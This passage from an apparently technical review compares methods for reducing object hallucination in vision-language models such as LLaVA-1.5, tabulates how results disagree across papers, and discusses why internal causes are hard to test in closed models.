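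The interventions can also raise or lower general ability. In Yin and colleagues' tests, ICT lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet from 38.9 to 33.4, while DMAS raised it slightly, to 39.3. DMAS also improved accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 52.8% to 62.3%. The paper's headline gain for DMAS on the MME hallucination questions is 94.66 points, but the gain over the paper's own greedy baseline is 55.00 points.

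### Disagreement between studies

A method can appear to work in one study but not in another, even when both use the same model and measure. The table shows CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, as reported in the papers that introduced DMAS, PTI, ResOT and FLASH.

| Method tested | DMAS paper | PTI paper | ResOT paper | FLASH paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.0 | 47.4 | 51.4 | 48.1 |
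| Visual contrastive decoding | 51.0 | – | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| VTI | 35.8 | 35.4 | 32.2 | – |
| VISTA | – | 20.4 | 43.6 | – |
| PAI | – | 22.8 | – | 47.8 |

VTI's results are fairly consistent across papers, and visual contrastive decoding has little effect in any of them, as in the controlled tests. But PAI either halves CHAIRs or has almost no effect, depending on the paper, and VISTA's results differ by 23 points. The unmodified models' scores differ by only 4 points, so different images and prompts probably don't explain these gaps. Different intervention strengths or implementations are more likely explanations.

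None of these comparisons is independent, because each comes from researchers presenting a competing method. An independent team could settle much of the disagreement by running every method at several strengths, plotting hallucination against recall, and reporting caption length and the results of a general ability test for each setting.

### Open and closed models

The internal evidence comes from models with public weights. Most have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, though a few are larger, such as InternVL2-26B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Patching and steering require access to activations, which companies generally don't provide for their closed models, so outsiders can't check whether the largest closed models hallucinate for the same reasons.

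The effects of these interventions may not carry over to much larger systems, since results differ considerably within model families even between 7 and 14 billion parameters. DMAS helped LLaVA-1.5-13B much less than the 7B version, and the circuit study found little similarity between the two InternVL3 models.

Closed models make similar errors. The frontier models that Asadi and colleagues tested described images they had never received, but the same behaviour could have a different internal cause. Researchers could test some predictions without access to activations. They could mask parts of an image to see whether the model stops mentioning an absent object, or mention an absent object in the conversation to see whether the model adds others. These experiments would show what influences a closed model's answers, but not which layers or heads are responsible.
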